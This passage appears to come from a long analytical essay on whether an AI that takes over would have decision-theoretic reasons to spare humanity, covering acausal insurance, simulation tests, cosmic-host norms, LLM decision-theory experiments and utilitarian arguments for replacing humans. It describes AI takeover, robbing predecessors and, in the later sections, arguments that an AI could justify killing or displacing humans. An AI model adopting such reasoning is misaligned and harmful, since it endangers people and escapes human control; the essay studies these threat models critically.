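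Successive generations can want different things and *m* can still be high. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants steel can both ask whether to spare a predecessor that can't stop them, and can reach the same answer for the same reasons. But different goals often change the problem. A successor that cares little about the distant future, or that has more to gain from its predecessor's property, may reason in the same way and decide to rob it. A far more capable successor may also notice arguments that its predecessor missed.

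The AI's own view could differ too. A commenter on Soares's argument suggested that some agents might see themselves as linked to anything that reasons roughly as they do, and others only to near-perfect copies of themselves, and that both kinds might be content to stay that way. If the successor followed causal decision theory, it would see no link. It would rob the AI whenever it benefited from doing so, so *m* would be zero and the AI would have no reason of this kind to honor humans.

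A known last generation would defeat the evidential version of the argument just as it defeats reciprocity, because the last AI has no successor whose choice could resemble its own. Updateless AIs might avoid this problem by choosing a policy before they know their place in the chain. Suppose exactly five generations of AI will follow humans. If all five honor their predecessors, each gives up 1, and the first four each get a benefit worth 2.5 to them. The total is 5 higher than if every generation robbed its predecessor, so an AI that didn't know its place would choose to honor. The last AI would then have to honor its predecessor knowing that it has no successor, much like the traveler who has reached town.

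But these AIs could do even better by leaving humans out. If the policy protected only AI predecessors, the first AI would save its payment of 1, no later AI would lose anything, and the total gain would rise to 6. An AI that knows it is an AI, but not where it is in the chain, therefore has reason to favor the same boundary between humans and AIs that threatened the argument from precedent. The updateless argument supports honoring humans only if the AI also doesn't know whether it is human, or if excluding humans is itself risky because a successor that reasoned the same way might decide that its own predecessor was a different kind of thing too.

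### How language models answer such problems

Researchers have begun to test which of these theories AI models follow. Oesterheld and colleagues published an early set of questions in 2024 and found that the models that understood decision theory best also tended to favor evidential answers over causal ones. According to Epoch AI, the set, now called DTBench, contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as questions about what a given theory recommends, and 130 are about what the model itself would do or endorse.

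The set provides little evidence about updateless choice because evidential and updateless reasoners agree on most of its problems. The table shows two cases where they agree and two where they don't.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Betrays | Cooperates | Cooperates |
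| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Pays |
| Blackmail by a perfect predictor | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

In the blackmail case, a company may be facing a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the company will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying is a sign that there is no scandal. But paying can't prevent a scandal, and a company that always refuses gets such letters only when it would have lost the $150 million anyway.

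Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the 2024 pattern still held in June, and that models also agreed more with evidential theory when they thought longer. The written reasoning suggested a different interpretation. In 102 cases, Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it thought functional and evidential theory agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it thought functional theory agreed with causal theory instead, and it chose that answer 10 times. One of those cases was the blackmail letter, which it recognized from the literature. Anthropic noted that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its answers.

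Results for Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, fit this interpretation less well. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, members of the team that made the test reviewed 17 questions on which the model hadn't fully agreed with evidential theory. Functional theory gave the same answer as evidential theory on 13 of them, so a preference for functional theory can't explain the disagreement on those. The team planned to add more questions like Parfit's hitchhiker to measure updateless choice separately.

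Models are more consistent about which theory they say they prefer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. In *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the leading models of early 2026 also showed the theory's characteristic pattern, taking one box in Newcomb's problem but choosing to smoke in a case where a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer and smoking itself is harmless. Models may have picked up these views from online writing by people who hold them. An AI that took functional decision theory seriously would also see the force of Soares's objection, so its preference for the theory is only mildly reassuring to humans.

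Training can also push models the other way. The Kimi experiment had copies of Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against each other. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The training compared each attempt with the others in its group of 16. If 12 copies cooperate and 4 betray, a cooperator averages about 0.47 points against the other 15 copies, while a betrayer averages 1.6. Training therefore reinforces betrayal, even though every copy gets 0 if they all betray.

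Afterward, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from purely evidential to purely causal, and 2 moved the other way. Real training is unlikely to include games this artificial, and nobody knows how strong the effect would be in more realistic settings or how easily other training could cancel it. If it is strong, AIs trained in competition with their own copies might come to see no link between their choices and their successors'.

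Kundu and colleagues measured how such links affect models' decisions by telling nine models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them, from 0 to 100%, and collecting ten decisions at each level. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed essentially every time. Six models cooperated more as the similarity rose, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but betrayed at higher levels. GPT 5.4 mini always betrayed, even when told the similarity was 100%, because it tended to treat the other player's decision as something it couldn't influence. A chain of generations that included such a model would break at the generation before it.

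The models that cooperated mostly did so out of self-interest. In their written reasoning, they seldom appealed to the good of both players and often predicted that a similar player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues also cite evidence that cooperation depends on whether a model expects to share the other player's reasoning, not on whether the other player is the same model. That would help a chain whose generations had very different designs. However, cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, and some models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Models that read each other's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves consistently rated it as high. An AI that overestimated its resemblance to its successor might honor humans even when the real link between them was too weak to justify it.

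## Bargains with distant or more powerful civilizations

An AI that expects no successors might still have to take other civilizations into account. The universe may hold many civilizations that it will never meet but that could predict its actions. It might also meet one older and stronger than itself, or be running in a simulation that such a civilization controls. Three further arguments for honoring humans rest on these possibilities. Unlike most of the arguments so far, these could restrain even a singleton, but they depend on beings that nobody has observed.

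### Insurance between civilizations

If humanity succeeds in aligning its AI, it could use a small part of its gains to help people in places where alignment failed. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes one way to do this, developing an idea Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. The successful civilization would run many convincing simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. If an AI took over one of these societies, the simulators would reward it only if it prevented other dangerous AIs, left the humans alone, and rewrote itself to let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to do all this before it became smart enough to find out whether it was in a simulation.

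The simulators would then reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harmed the humans could get at most a computer to run on. An AI that had taken over the real Earth could not tell whether its world was real or simulated. If it spared the humans, it would lose one planet in the first case and gain ten in the second.

Nate Soares, whose case against decision-theoretic bargains appeared in the previous section, replied that the number of simulations makes no difference. An AI that wants paperclips anywhere in existence will ask how many its policy produces in total, and running a trillion copies of the AI doesn't increase what the simulators can pay. Matolcsi accepted this for an ideally rational AI but would still run the simulations, because the first AI to take over may not be ideally rational. Without them, the argument has five premises:

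1. Some civilizations align their AI and come to control large resources.
2. Some of these will pay to save the makers of AIs elsewhere.
3. They can predict whether such an AI would spare its makers, and it can predict that they would pay.
4. The AI values what they would give it, even if it never sees it.
5. The payment is worth more to the AI than what it gives up.

Let *a* be the share of civilizations that succeed, *f* the fraction of their resources that they spend on rescues, and *c* the fraction that each unaligned AI gives up by sparing its makers. If all civilizations control equal resources, the payments cover the cost when

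*a* × *f* > (1 − *a*) × *c*.

As in the creation bargain, *c* is mostly the loss from delay, since the AI couldn't turn the whole Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of reach. Competition from expanding aliens could raise the loss to one part in 100 million. The table shows what successful civilizations would have to give in return for one year of delay.

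| Share of civilizations that succeed | Fraction they must pay at the lower cost | Fraction they must pay at the higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1 in 560 million | 1 in 11 million |
| 1% | 1 in 51 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 5 | More than they have |

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought that evolved life might well control half of all resources. More cautiously, he supposed that it controls 1% and uses a millionth of that for rescues, which would just meet the higher resource requirement.

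### Whether enough civilizations succeed

Soares doubted that success is that common among civilizations like ours. Giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't imply that 20% of similar civilizations succeed, because the person making the estimate may only be unsure which way a nearly settled question will turn out.

He framed this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Suppose humanity fails in our branch, and success would have required 75 even-odds events to go the other way. Successful branches would then make up about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total. Even by giving up everything they had, they could not obtain a single star for the failed branches.

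Matolcsi found it hard to believe that history is so settled, and asked why the comparison should start from the present instead of 200 years ago. Soares agreed that going back 50 years makes success much easier to reach, since small changes would lead to different people being born. But survivors who branched off that early would have many more lost civilizations to rescue and less reason to care about ours in particular.

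Greenblatt's simplest model has three planets, each with a 50% chance of losing to its AI. Before they know the outcome, they agree that any winner will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on saving the others. If the outcomes are independent, people die only when all three planets lose, so the risk falls from 50% to 12.5%. If all three are certain to share the same fate, the agreement doesn't reduce the risk. If there is a 50% chance that all three share the same fate, and the outcomes are otherwise independent, the risk is about 31%.

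Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumor who wants to join an insurance pool. He argued that competent civilizations can see they aren't smokers, so they have no reason to let humanity in. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, and that an updateless civilization would keep to the agreement it would have made then. Soares was skeptical of an agreement that seemed to hold only if civilizations judged it without considering their own competence.

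Greenblatt thought the pool could consist of civilizations that look equally competent to ours from where we stand, without any that are clearly more competent. He thought more than 0.1% of them would probably succeed at alignment, even if it turned out to be very hard. At the higher figure in the table, they would have to give up about one part in 100,000 of their resources. It seems they could spare that much, but the argument depends heavily on the 0.1% figure, which is a guess about civilizations that nobody has seen.

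### Trade or charity

Even if someone secures humanity's rescue, humans may have done little to bring it about. Soares compared humans who take credit for such a rescue to a child who sees a fireman save a woman and says they would do it too if they were "that big and strong." An insurer would cover only civilizations that would have done the same in its position. People who say they would rescue doomed aliens rarely add that condition, which suggests they are thinking of charity.

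An AI that only wants the payment has no reason to care whether the payer is acting out of charity or under an insurance agreement. The difference matters to humans, because under an insurance agreement their own willingness to pay would affect whether anyone paid for them. If the payments are charity, humans can only hope that others are generous.

The payers would also have to keep paying after the danger had passed. One participant in the discussion asked why a future person would honor the promise any more than an adult would honor a childhood vow to spend a fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought someone who had solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of a fortune would probably keep that promise. But he gave up the idea of an unconditional commitment, partly because acausal bargaining might expose civilizations to blackmail. He promised instead to support the rescues if no serious new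 objection appeared.

A successful civilization that broke its promise would keep the resources it had promised, but its choice would also be evidence that similar civilizations break their promises, including any that might otherwise have given up resources to help its people in places where they lost. Breaking the promise would not make it any less similar to those civilizations. But this would matter only to a civilization that treated such evidence as a reason to keep its promise and still cared about the places where its people had lost.

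The civilizations giving up planets must also value saving a first planet more than keeping several extra ones. A civilization that wanted as many happy lives as possible, anywhere, would lose by giving up ten planets to save one. Matolcsi thinks many people would accept the exchange because they don't want their friends and families to die. Another participant pointed out that such trades can't increase the total share of the universe that humans control. They only spread the benefits of success to places where humans failed, so they are no substitute for solving alignment.

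Soares had also argued that distant civilizations would struggle to work out which AIs really existed and what each one wanted, so they might offer gold to an AI that wanted paperclips. He and Matolcsi tried to settle this with a $100 bet. While they were discussing the terms, Soares conceded that the civilizations making the offers would not need to identify the exact AI. He also conceded that a meaningful share of rescuers might act out of obligation. He still thought it more accurate to say that the AI might sell humans to aliens, who could have strange purposes, such as wanting only scans of human brains.

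That sale would not honor humans. Matolcsi would still pay for it, but less. An AI that killed people and ran copies of their minds in a pleasant virtual world would get two planets, instead of the ten it would get for leaving them alone. He would also reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He admits that this reduction wouldn't do much to deter killing during the takeover, because the whole universe would be at stake. An AI would have no reason to attack Papua New Guinea needlessly, but it might still attack the United States if that improved its chances of winning.

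### An AI that does not know its rank

In Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, an AI wakes near the center of a galaxy more than two billion years ago. It reasons that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe, and that an older one would have an overwhelming advantage. It therefore simulates this imagined older brother to negotiate its own surrender. The older brother is frightened too, because it had the same evidence when it woke and also concluded that something stronger probably existed.

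The two agree on a rule that each would want before knowing which is stronger. The stronger will protect the weaker's values when this isn't too inconvenient, or at least leave it a star system of its own. The older brother describes two civilizations a thousand light years apart. An AI that wakes in one of them can't tell whether the other already has an AI whose ships are on the way. Under the rule, each AI gives up a little to turn an even chance of destruction into near-certain survival.

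Applied to humans, the argument has these premises:

1. The AI can't rule out that a stronger power will meet it or is already simulating it.
2. That power will treat the AI according to how the AI treats those weaker than itself.
3. The AI must choose before it learns its rank, or must follow the policy it would have chosen then.
4. Humans count among the weaker parties whose treatment matters.
5. The protection is worth more to the AI than what it costs to honor humans.

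A reader of the story noticed that the last premise depends on the AI's goals. An AI that values twice the resources exactly twice as much would prefer a 50.001% chance of getting the whole universe to a guarantee of half. Honoring humans takes much less than half, but the protection the AI gets in return may be just as small.

Suppose that by honoring humans, the AI gains one planet if it is the weaker party, which has probability *p*, and gives up one planet otherwise. If it values every planet equally, honoring humans is worthwhile only when *p* is above one half. At Matolcsi's rate of ten planets received for each one given up, *p* has to be above one in eleven, or about 9%. Even at a rate of one for one, an AI that values its first planet a thousand times as much as its last should honor humans if *p* is above about 0.1%. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that mainly wants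 to survive or has a limited task to finish.

The story's rule might also leave humans out. The younger AI first promises to compromise with superintelligences that have made the same promise. Humans can't make a promise that a superintelligence could verify, so the compromise may not include them. The older AI also demands that the younger one spare any civilization that might one day create a superintelligence, and threatens to destroy the younger AI if it doesn't. But this would protect humans mainly until they had built their own AI. If that AI displaced them, it would need some other reason to spare them, because its promise would cover only the makers of other AIs.

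Another reader objected to the threat. An AI whose makers were killed before they could build it can't retaliate, and an AI that does exist gains nothing by starting a dangerous war over what its enemy would have done if the AI had not existed. In the story, the older brother answers this by acting as though its choice could determine whether it ever came to exist, much like the traveler in Parfit's hitchhiker. An AI that rejects updateless choice would have no reason to make the threat.

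One reader proposed the opposite policy of killing every younger rival to ensure the AI is the oldest. This policy would fail if the AI later met a stronger power whose light had not yet reached it. Age might also be a poor guide to strength. Another reader expected an AI's power to grow quickly at first, and then only as fast as it could reach new stars. Where the AI started would then matter more than when, so even a very old AI might be unsure of its rank.

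### Tests of how an AI treats the weak

The Karma Tests proposal turns the story's lesson into an experiment. A powerful civilization would put AIs in simulated worlds and reward those that were kind to weaker agents of any sort. The simulators might interfere with an AI's reasoning about how likely humans were to win. An AI with an apparent proof that humans always lose, and so could never reward it, would then have to consider that the proof might be part of the test. Being kind to humans, octopuses and insects alike would take few of the AI's resources, because roughly 10²² stars are within reach.

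An AI with this much doubt would find it hard to guess confidently what the testers want. They might be crystal beings that care about rocks. If the AI also doubts its own logic, it can't assume that the testers evolved, or that few of them enjoy torture. The proposal protects humans only if the testers are still unusually likely to test for kindness to the weak.

Another problem is that an AI might put off committing to honor humans until it knew whether more powerful civilizations existed. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, notes that some selfish reasons for following moral norms depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilization might lose. He was writing about humanity's future, but the same applies to an AI, which would have less selfish reason to honor humans once it had looked for simulators or stronger powers and found no sign of them. Matolcsi tries to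 prevent this by rewarding only AIs that bind themselves before they investigate. An AI that thought a simulation likely enough would accept this condition, and would remain bound even if it later became confident that its world was real.

### Cooperation without separate deals

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way for distant agents to cooperate without bargaining. In a large enough universe, many agents will make decisions in much the same way as any given agent. If that agent helps the others achieve what they value, its choice is evidence that they will do the same for it. The essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes this multiverse-wide cooperation from acausal trade because the cooperation relies on similarity between agents, not negotiated exchange. Under this theory, agents have less reason to cooperate the less similar they are.

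Four premises connect this to humans:

1. Many agents elsewhere make decisions in a similar way to the AI.
2. The AI treats its own choice as evidence about theirs.
3. Some of them want displaced makers such as humans to be left alone.
4. What these agents give in return outweighs what the AI and others like it give up.

Suppose there are 1,000 AIs. Half care about displaced civilizations wherever they are, and half want only paperclips. Each paperclip AI can spare its makers by giving up 1 unit of paperclips, and each caring AI can make 2 units as a favor. If everyone cooperates, the paperclip AIs together give up 500 units and gain 1,000. The AIs don't have to be very similar, because there are so many of them. A paperclip AI should spare its makers if doing so raises the chance that each of the others cooperates by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

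The result changes if 900 of the 1,000 want only paperclips. Those 900 would lose 900 units and gain only 200, so each caring AI would have to make more than 9 units instead of 2. The insurance argument uses the same arithmetic. Reasoning from similarity removes the need for a contract, but somebody still has to supply enough of what the misaligned AIs want.

### Norms that most civilizations might accept

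According to a theory known as acausal normalcy, distant civilizations probably share broad norms more often than they make detailed deals. To reach a deal through simulation, one civilization might have to simulate another that was simulating the first, and so on endlessly. Each could save a lot of computation by working out an argument that both would accept. Asking what nearly every civilization would accept would also be more efficient than bargaining with them one at a time.

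Agreement of this kind sounds circular, since each civilization supports a norm because the others do. A result in logic called Payor's lemma shows how the circle can close. Let *x* be the statement that everyone supports a norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose the civilizations' policies guarantee that □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. In words, they will support the norm if they can prove that a proof of general support would be enough to produce it. Then *x* follows in four steps:

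1. If *x* is true, then the statement "□*x* → *x*" is also true.
2. So if *x* is provable, "□*x* → *x*" is provable too.
3. By the civilizations' policy, this leads to *x*. We have therefore proved that □*x* → *x*.
4. Since we have proved that statement, it is provable, and the policy gives *x*.

The lemma doesn't determine which norm to support. It would work equally well for a norm that allowed strong civilizations to rob weak ones. The theory's favored candidates are norms against crossing boundaries without consent, where a boundary could be a person's skin, the fence around a home or a national border. An AI that followed such a norm toward humans would come close to honoring them. But the theory's author strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey these norms, and doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

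One reader asked why civilizations would settle on norms instead of combining all their goals into one. The author replied that a merger needs norms too, because the parties must decide how to weigh each other's goals and what to do about an agent that exaggerates its preferences to get a larger share.

Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the powers whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale, which might include distant civilizations, simulators or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists. The host could influence an AI beyond its reach by doing more or less of what the AI wants in places the host controls, depending on how it expects the AI to behave. An AI might also have moral reasons to follow the host's norms. Similarly, a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment may have reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if the passenger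 is strong enough to insist on closing it.

This comparison doesn't imply that the norms will favor humans. Bostrom wants humans to approach the host with humility, and warns that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be objectionable. The host might also want humanity to build superintelligence, since a cooperative one would be a useful trading partner. But the host could value that partner highly without caring whether the humans who built it kept their property.

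*What can we say about the cosmic host* lists several conditions that must hold for such norms to exist and matter. Advanced civilizations must be rational in a recognizable sense, some must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about the wider universe. We must have reason to follow some of those preferences, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Civilizations might instead hide from one another for fear of attack, or sleep for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If one power could impose its rules on everyone with almost no effort, the result would be domination in the essay's terms, because a norm depends on several parties expecting one another to comply.

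The essay also suggests a few norms that cooperative agents might share, including giving some weight to every being whose welfare matters and not irreversibly destroying valuable things. These two would give humans considerable protection, but they assume agents that are already reflective and cooperative. In early tests that the essay previews, language models kept returning to human-centered views even when their instructions encouraged a wider perspective. This is mildly encouraging for humans, though results from models trained on human writing are weak evidence of what aliens would accept.

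### The invented-beings objection

Assadi objected on AXRP that one can invent beings with any preference. For each civilization that would reward an AI for sparing humans, someone can imagine another that would reward it for killing them. If the AI gave both the same weight, the two incentives would cancel out. Filan replied that evolved civilizations are a narrower class.

His reply weakens the idea that the rewards cancel out. Evolved beings usually want to survive, and many may sympathize with others who are losing control of their AI. They have less obvious reason to spend resources on having strangers killed. But his reply doesn't show that sympathetic civilizations are numerous, or that they would care about humans more than about the other creatures an AI might harm.

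A reader of Matolcsi's proposal illustrated this difficulty with crows. The descendants of crows may have built a successful AI somewhere, and they might reward anyone who treats crows well. Humans should then stop mistreating crows immediately, for the same reason that an AI should spare humans. Matolcsi answered that some people who survived the arrival of powerful AI would remember fearing for their families and wishing for such a bargain, whereas no crow ever feared losing a war to primates and hoped that its descendants would reward merciful primates elsewhere. He agreed that simulators might care about animals, but thought this gave humans a weaker reason to treat animals well than an AI would have to spare humans.

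The relevant class is therefore civilizations that built AI while unsure whether they would survive it, which is narrower than evolved life in general. Humans belong to that class, so they have some evidence of what its members want, but no evidence of how many survive.

AIs that won could also make offers. One might simulate its younger self and reward that self for pursuing its goals without regard for humans. Matolcsi thinks humans could usually outbid such an AI for the Earth, because some humans would give several distant planets to save it, while an AI that valued all planets equally would not. Humans would lose that advantage if aligned civilizations were so rare that they had to divide what they offered among an enormous number of AIs.

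Most of the powers in any wider community might therefore be misaligned AIs. Bostrom suggests that the host would probably care less about a new AI's goals than about how cooperative it was, which depends partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied. Human values seem fairly easy to satisfy, since people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. If misaligned AIs mostly had competing goals that could use unlimited resources, they might prefer that humans align their AI. If they all shared one goal, they might prefer a misaligned AI that shared it too.

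Whether these AIs would want to protect makers who had already lost is a separate question. Many of them might have robbed their own makers, and they would be unlikely to support a norm that condemned them for it. They could agree to respect one another's boundaries as they stood after the takeovers, which would leave humans outside the agreement. AIs that were still unsure of their rank would have a reason to protect the weak as well, in case they were weak themselves. The oldest and strongest AIs would be the least unsure, so they might refuse to support such a norm unless they had committed to it when they were young.

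## Whether the argument binds an AI that would make a better world

Nearly every argument so far appeals to an AI's wish to protect itself, its property or its goals. Suppose instead that an AI wants the best possible world, no matter who lives in it. It believes its civilization would be better than ours, and it would gladly yield to an even better one. Premise 3, that the AI cares how its successors treat it, then fails. A better successor that took the AI's savings would put them to better use, so the AI has no selfish reason to leave human savings alone. It would still have reason to fear a successor that wrongly believed it was better.

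### The case for stepping aside

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. Shiller assumes people will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, love and joy. He also assumes these minds need not share human faults such as aging, cruelty and prejudice, which humans have because evolution favored survival over well-being.

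Most people agree that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving later generations much worse off, even though our choices also affect who will be born. Shiller thinks anyone who accepts this should also accept a duty to make later generations much better off when that requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. If our choices determine who exists, we can't make any particular future person better or worse off. We can only bring about a group that lives well or a different group that lives less well. It is therefore hard to see why harming the future would be wrong but failing to benefit it would not.

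He concludes that once artificial creatures can live significantly better lives on fewer resources, replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species." To those who think struggle gives life its value, he replies that designers could give the new creatures the most beneficial amount of imperfection. Medicine might improve humans too, but starting from scratch is probably easier, and humans would still need land and food. If human existence adds valuable diversity, a token number of people in small communities would be enough to preserve it.

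Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no one governs humanity with a unified point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, and he warns against feeling entitled to have things our way because we were here first. Patel accepted the four reasons but was not reassured. He replied that Nazis were human too, and that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s still had good reason to ask what kind of change it would be.

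Neither Shiller nor Sutton defends conquest. Shiller's proposal rules out forcing the change on living people, and he imagines each human generation being smaller than the last and living alongside artificial descendants. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. An AI that killed or robbed humans to make a better world would need a different justification.

### From consent to force

It might find one in traditional utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if no available alternative would produce a greater sum of well-being. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) describes a case called Suboptimal Earth, in which someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. The theory implies that this would be right. Knutsson raises the case, without endorsing the killing,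 to answer utilitarians who reject a rival theory, concerned only with reducing suffering, because it seems to approve of destroying the world.

Knutsson finds it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI would be best by utilitarian standards, because an AI released to kill everyone might fail and cause vast suffering instead. But he adds that an agent might someday be so confident in an AI's values that killing everyone would be best by those standards.

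The paper prompted a forum discussion, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, begun by richard_ngo (2019). Carl Shulman, who is sympathetic to consequentialism but not a utilitarian, argued that people with different moral views gain more from trade than from conflict, so utilitarians should commit in advance not to ruin things for everyone else. He thought it would be absurdly overconfident to refuse to leave existing beings even one of the billions of available galaxies.

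Knutsson asked what would restrain a dictator who had made no such commitment and was strong enough to ignore everyone else. Shulman suggested that the dictator might be in a simulation or might later meet aliens, which Knutsson considered too speculative to rely on. Wei Dai then offered a version without a dictator, in which nearly all humans are utilitarians and choose to make way for happier beings. Another participant found this much less repugnant because the humans would be acting on their own beliefs, so coercion was a large part of that participant's objection to the original case.

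A benevolent AI with overwhelming power would be in the dictator's position. It would not need to trade with humans, so any reason for restraint would have to come from its own aim of making the world better.

### Generations that judge themselves

Act consequentialism calls an act wrong if some alternative would have had better results. Rule consequentialism calls it wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), even act consequentialists almost never advise people to decide each case by calculating. People often lack the information, and getting it may not be worth the effort. They also make mistakes, especially in their own favor. Finally, nobody could trust neighbors who would lie or steal whenever they convinced themselves it was for the best, though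 philosophers disagree about whether trust would collapse.

The rule "displace your predecessors when you judge yourself better" would work well if every generation judged correctly, but generations that judge wrongly will follow it too. As with passing on goals, if each generation has a 90% chance of judging correctly, the chance that ten in a row do so is only about 35%.

That figure overstates the danger if later generations can undo a mistake. Suppose half of all mistakes are reversible. Each succession then has a 95% chance of avoiding a lasting mistake, and ten in a row have about a 60% chance.

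| Chance that each succession avoids a lasting mistake | Five in a row | Ten in a row | Twenty in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Some mistakes would be very hard to reverse. A generation with bad values could refuse to build successors, or build only successors that shared those values. If it had killed its predecessors, there might be nobody left who remembered what the world had lost.

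Even if each generation compares itself with its predecessor correctly 90% of the time, fewer than 90% of displacements may be justified. If only one generation in ten is really better, then out of 100 generations, 9 will correctly judge themselves better and 9 will do so wrongly, so half of the displacements will be mistakes.

The judges are also likely to be biased, because each generation will judge by its own values. Joe Carlsmith makes a related point about whether people today should try to influence the values of future humans. Nearly any being is glad that nobody steered history toward beings with different values. Even beings that wanted to maximize suffering would be glad, so we can't tell from their approval whether the change in values was good.

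Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the earlier generation would approve after careful thought. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. An AI could apply this test by trying to persuade humans that its world would be better. Chakrabarti asks an AI that believes it shares human values to hold long discussions with a representative group of people before replacing humanity. If it thinks those values require exterminating humanity, it should consider that a sign error in its computation may have made it pursue the opposite of what it intends.

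### Succession by consent

An alternative rule would let a generation take over only with its predecessors' consent and require it to honor them afterward. Requiring consent adds a second judgment, made by predecessors with different values and blind spots.

Suppose AIs propose 1,000 takeovers, of which 900 are good and 100 are mistaken, and predecessors block 80% of the mistaken ones and 10% of the good ones. Then 810 good takeovers and 20 mistaken ones go ahead. About 98% of the takeovers that happen are improvements, and the chance that ten in a row are all improvements rises from 35% to 78%. If predecessors block only 20% of the mistaken ones, that chance rises to just 39%. Consent is therefore a useful check only if humans can notice errors that the AI has missed. An AI that could talk people into anything would get their consent without learning whether it was right. To notice such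 errors, people would need time, independent advice and perhaps help from other AIs.

The rule can't require unanimous consent, because that would give every holdout a veto. A workable version would let willing people hand over what is theirs and let those who refuse keep their lives and property. The AI could build its better world everywhere else.

Honoring predecessors also preserves a chance to correct a mistake. Chakrabarti points out that an AI may later discover reasons to value humans, and that recreating them might take more resources than keeping them. Surviving humans might also notice that something had gone wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is mistaken, in which case its world is worthless unless someone corrects it. If honoring humans takes 1% of all resources, it is worthwhile as long as it gives at least a 9% chance of correcting the mistake. If it takes only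 a millionth, a chance of about 1 in 110,000 is enough.

This reason for honoring humans doesn't depend on successors, so it could restrain even a benevolent singleton that had some doubt about its own judgment.

### An AI that is sure

The calculation no longer favors honoring humans if the AI's chance of being wrong is smaller than the share of resources it would have to give up. An AI that put its chance of being wrong at one in 10 million would not give up a millionth of its resources, even if surviving humans were certain to correct any mistake. It might propose an exception to the rule for generations that know they are right.

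Rule consequentialists face a general form of this problem. If stealing would do more good than harm in some case, a rule that allows it in that case seems better than a plain ban. After enough such exceptions, the rules would require exactly what act consequentialism requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that rule consequentialists should compare the effects of teaching and accepting rules, not just of obeying them. A rule full of exceptions tempts people to decide that an exception applies, and makes others less sure that their property is safe. Long rules also take more effort to teach. That effort might be small for AIs, which could copy a complicated rule into every new system, but the temptation and the loss of confidence would remain.

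If the argument made an exception for AIs that were certain, any AI that felt certain could use it, even if it was wrong. Suppose that 90% of the generations that judge correctly feel certain, and so do half of those that judge wrongly. Out of 1,000 generations, 900 of them right, the exception would allow 810 justified takeovers and 50 mistaken ones. The chance that ten takeovers in a row were all justified would then be about 55%. That is better than the 35% chance without a certainty requirement, but much worse than the 78% that a good independent check would give.

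Knutsson doubts that appeals to rules or good dispositions can rule out killing everyone. If act consequentialism is true, the killing could be right even if someone with the best general habits would never do it. The best habits may also differ from person to person, and a leader with unusual power might do the most good by being prepared to kill. And if people should ever calculate consequences, they should surely do so when the stakes are this high.

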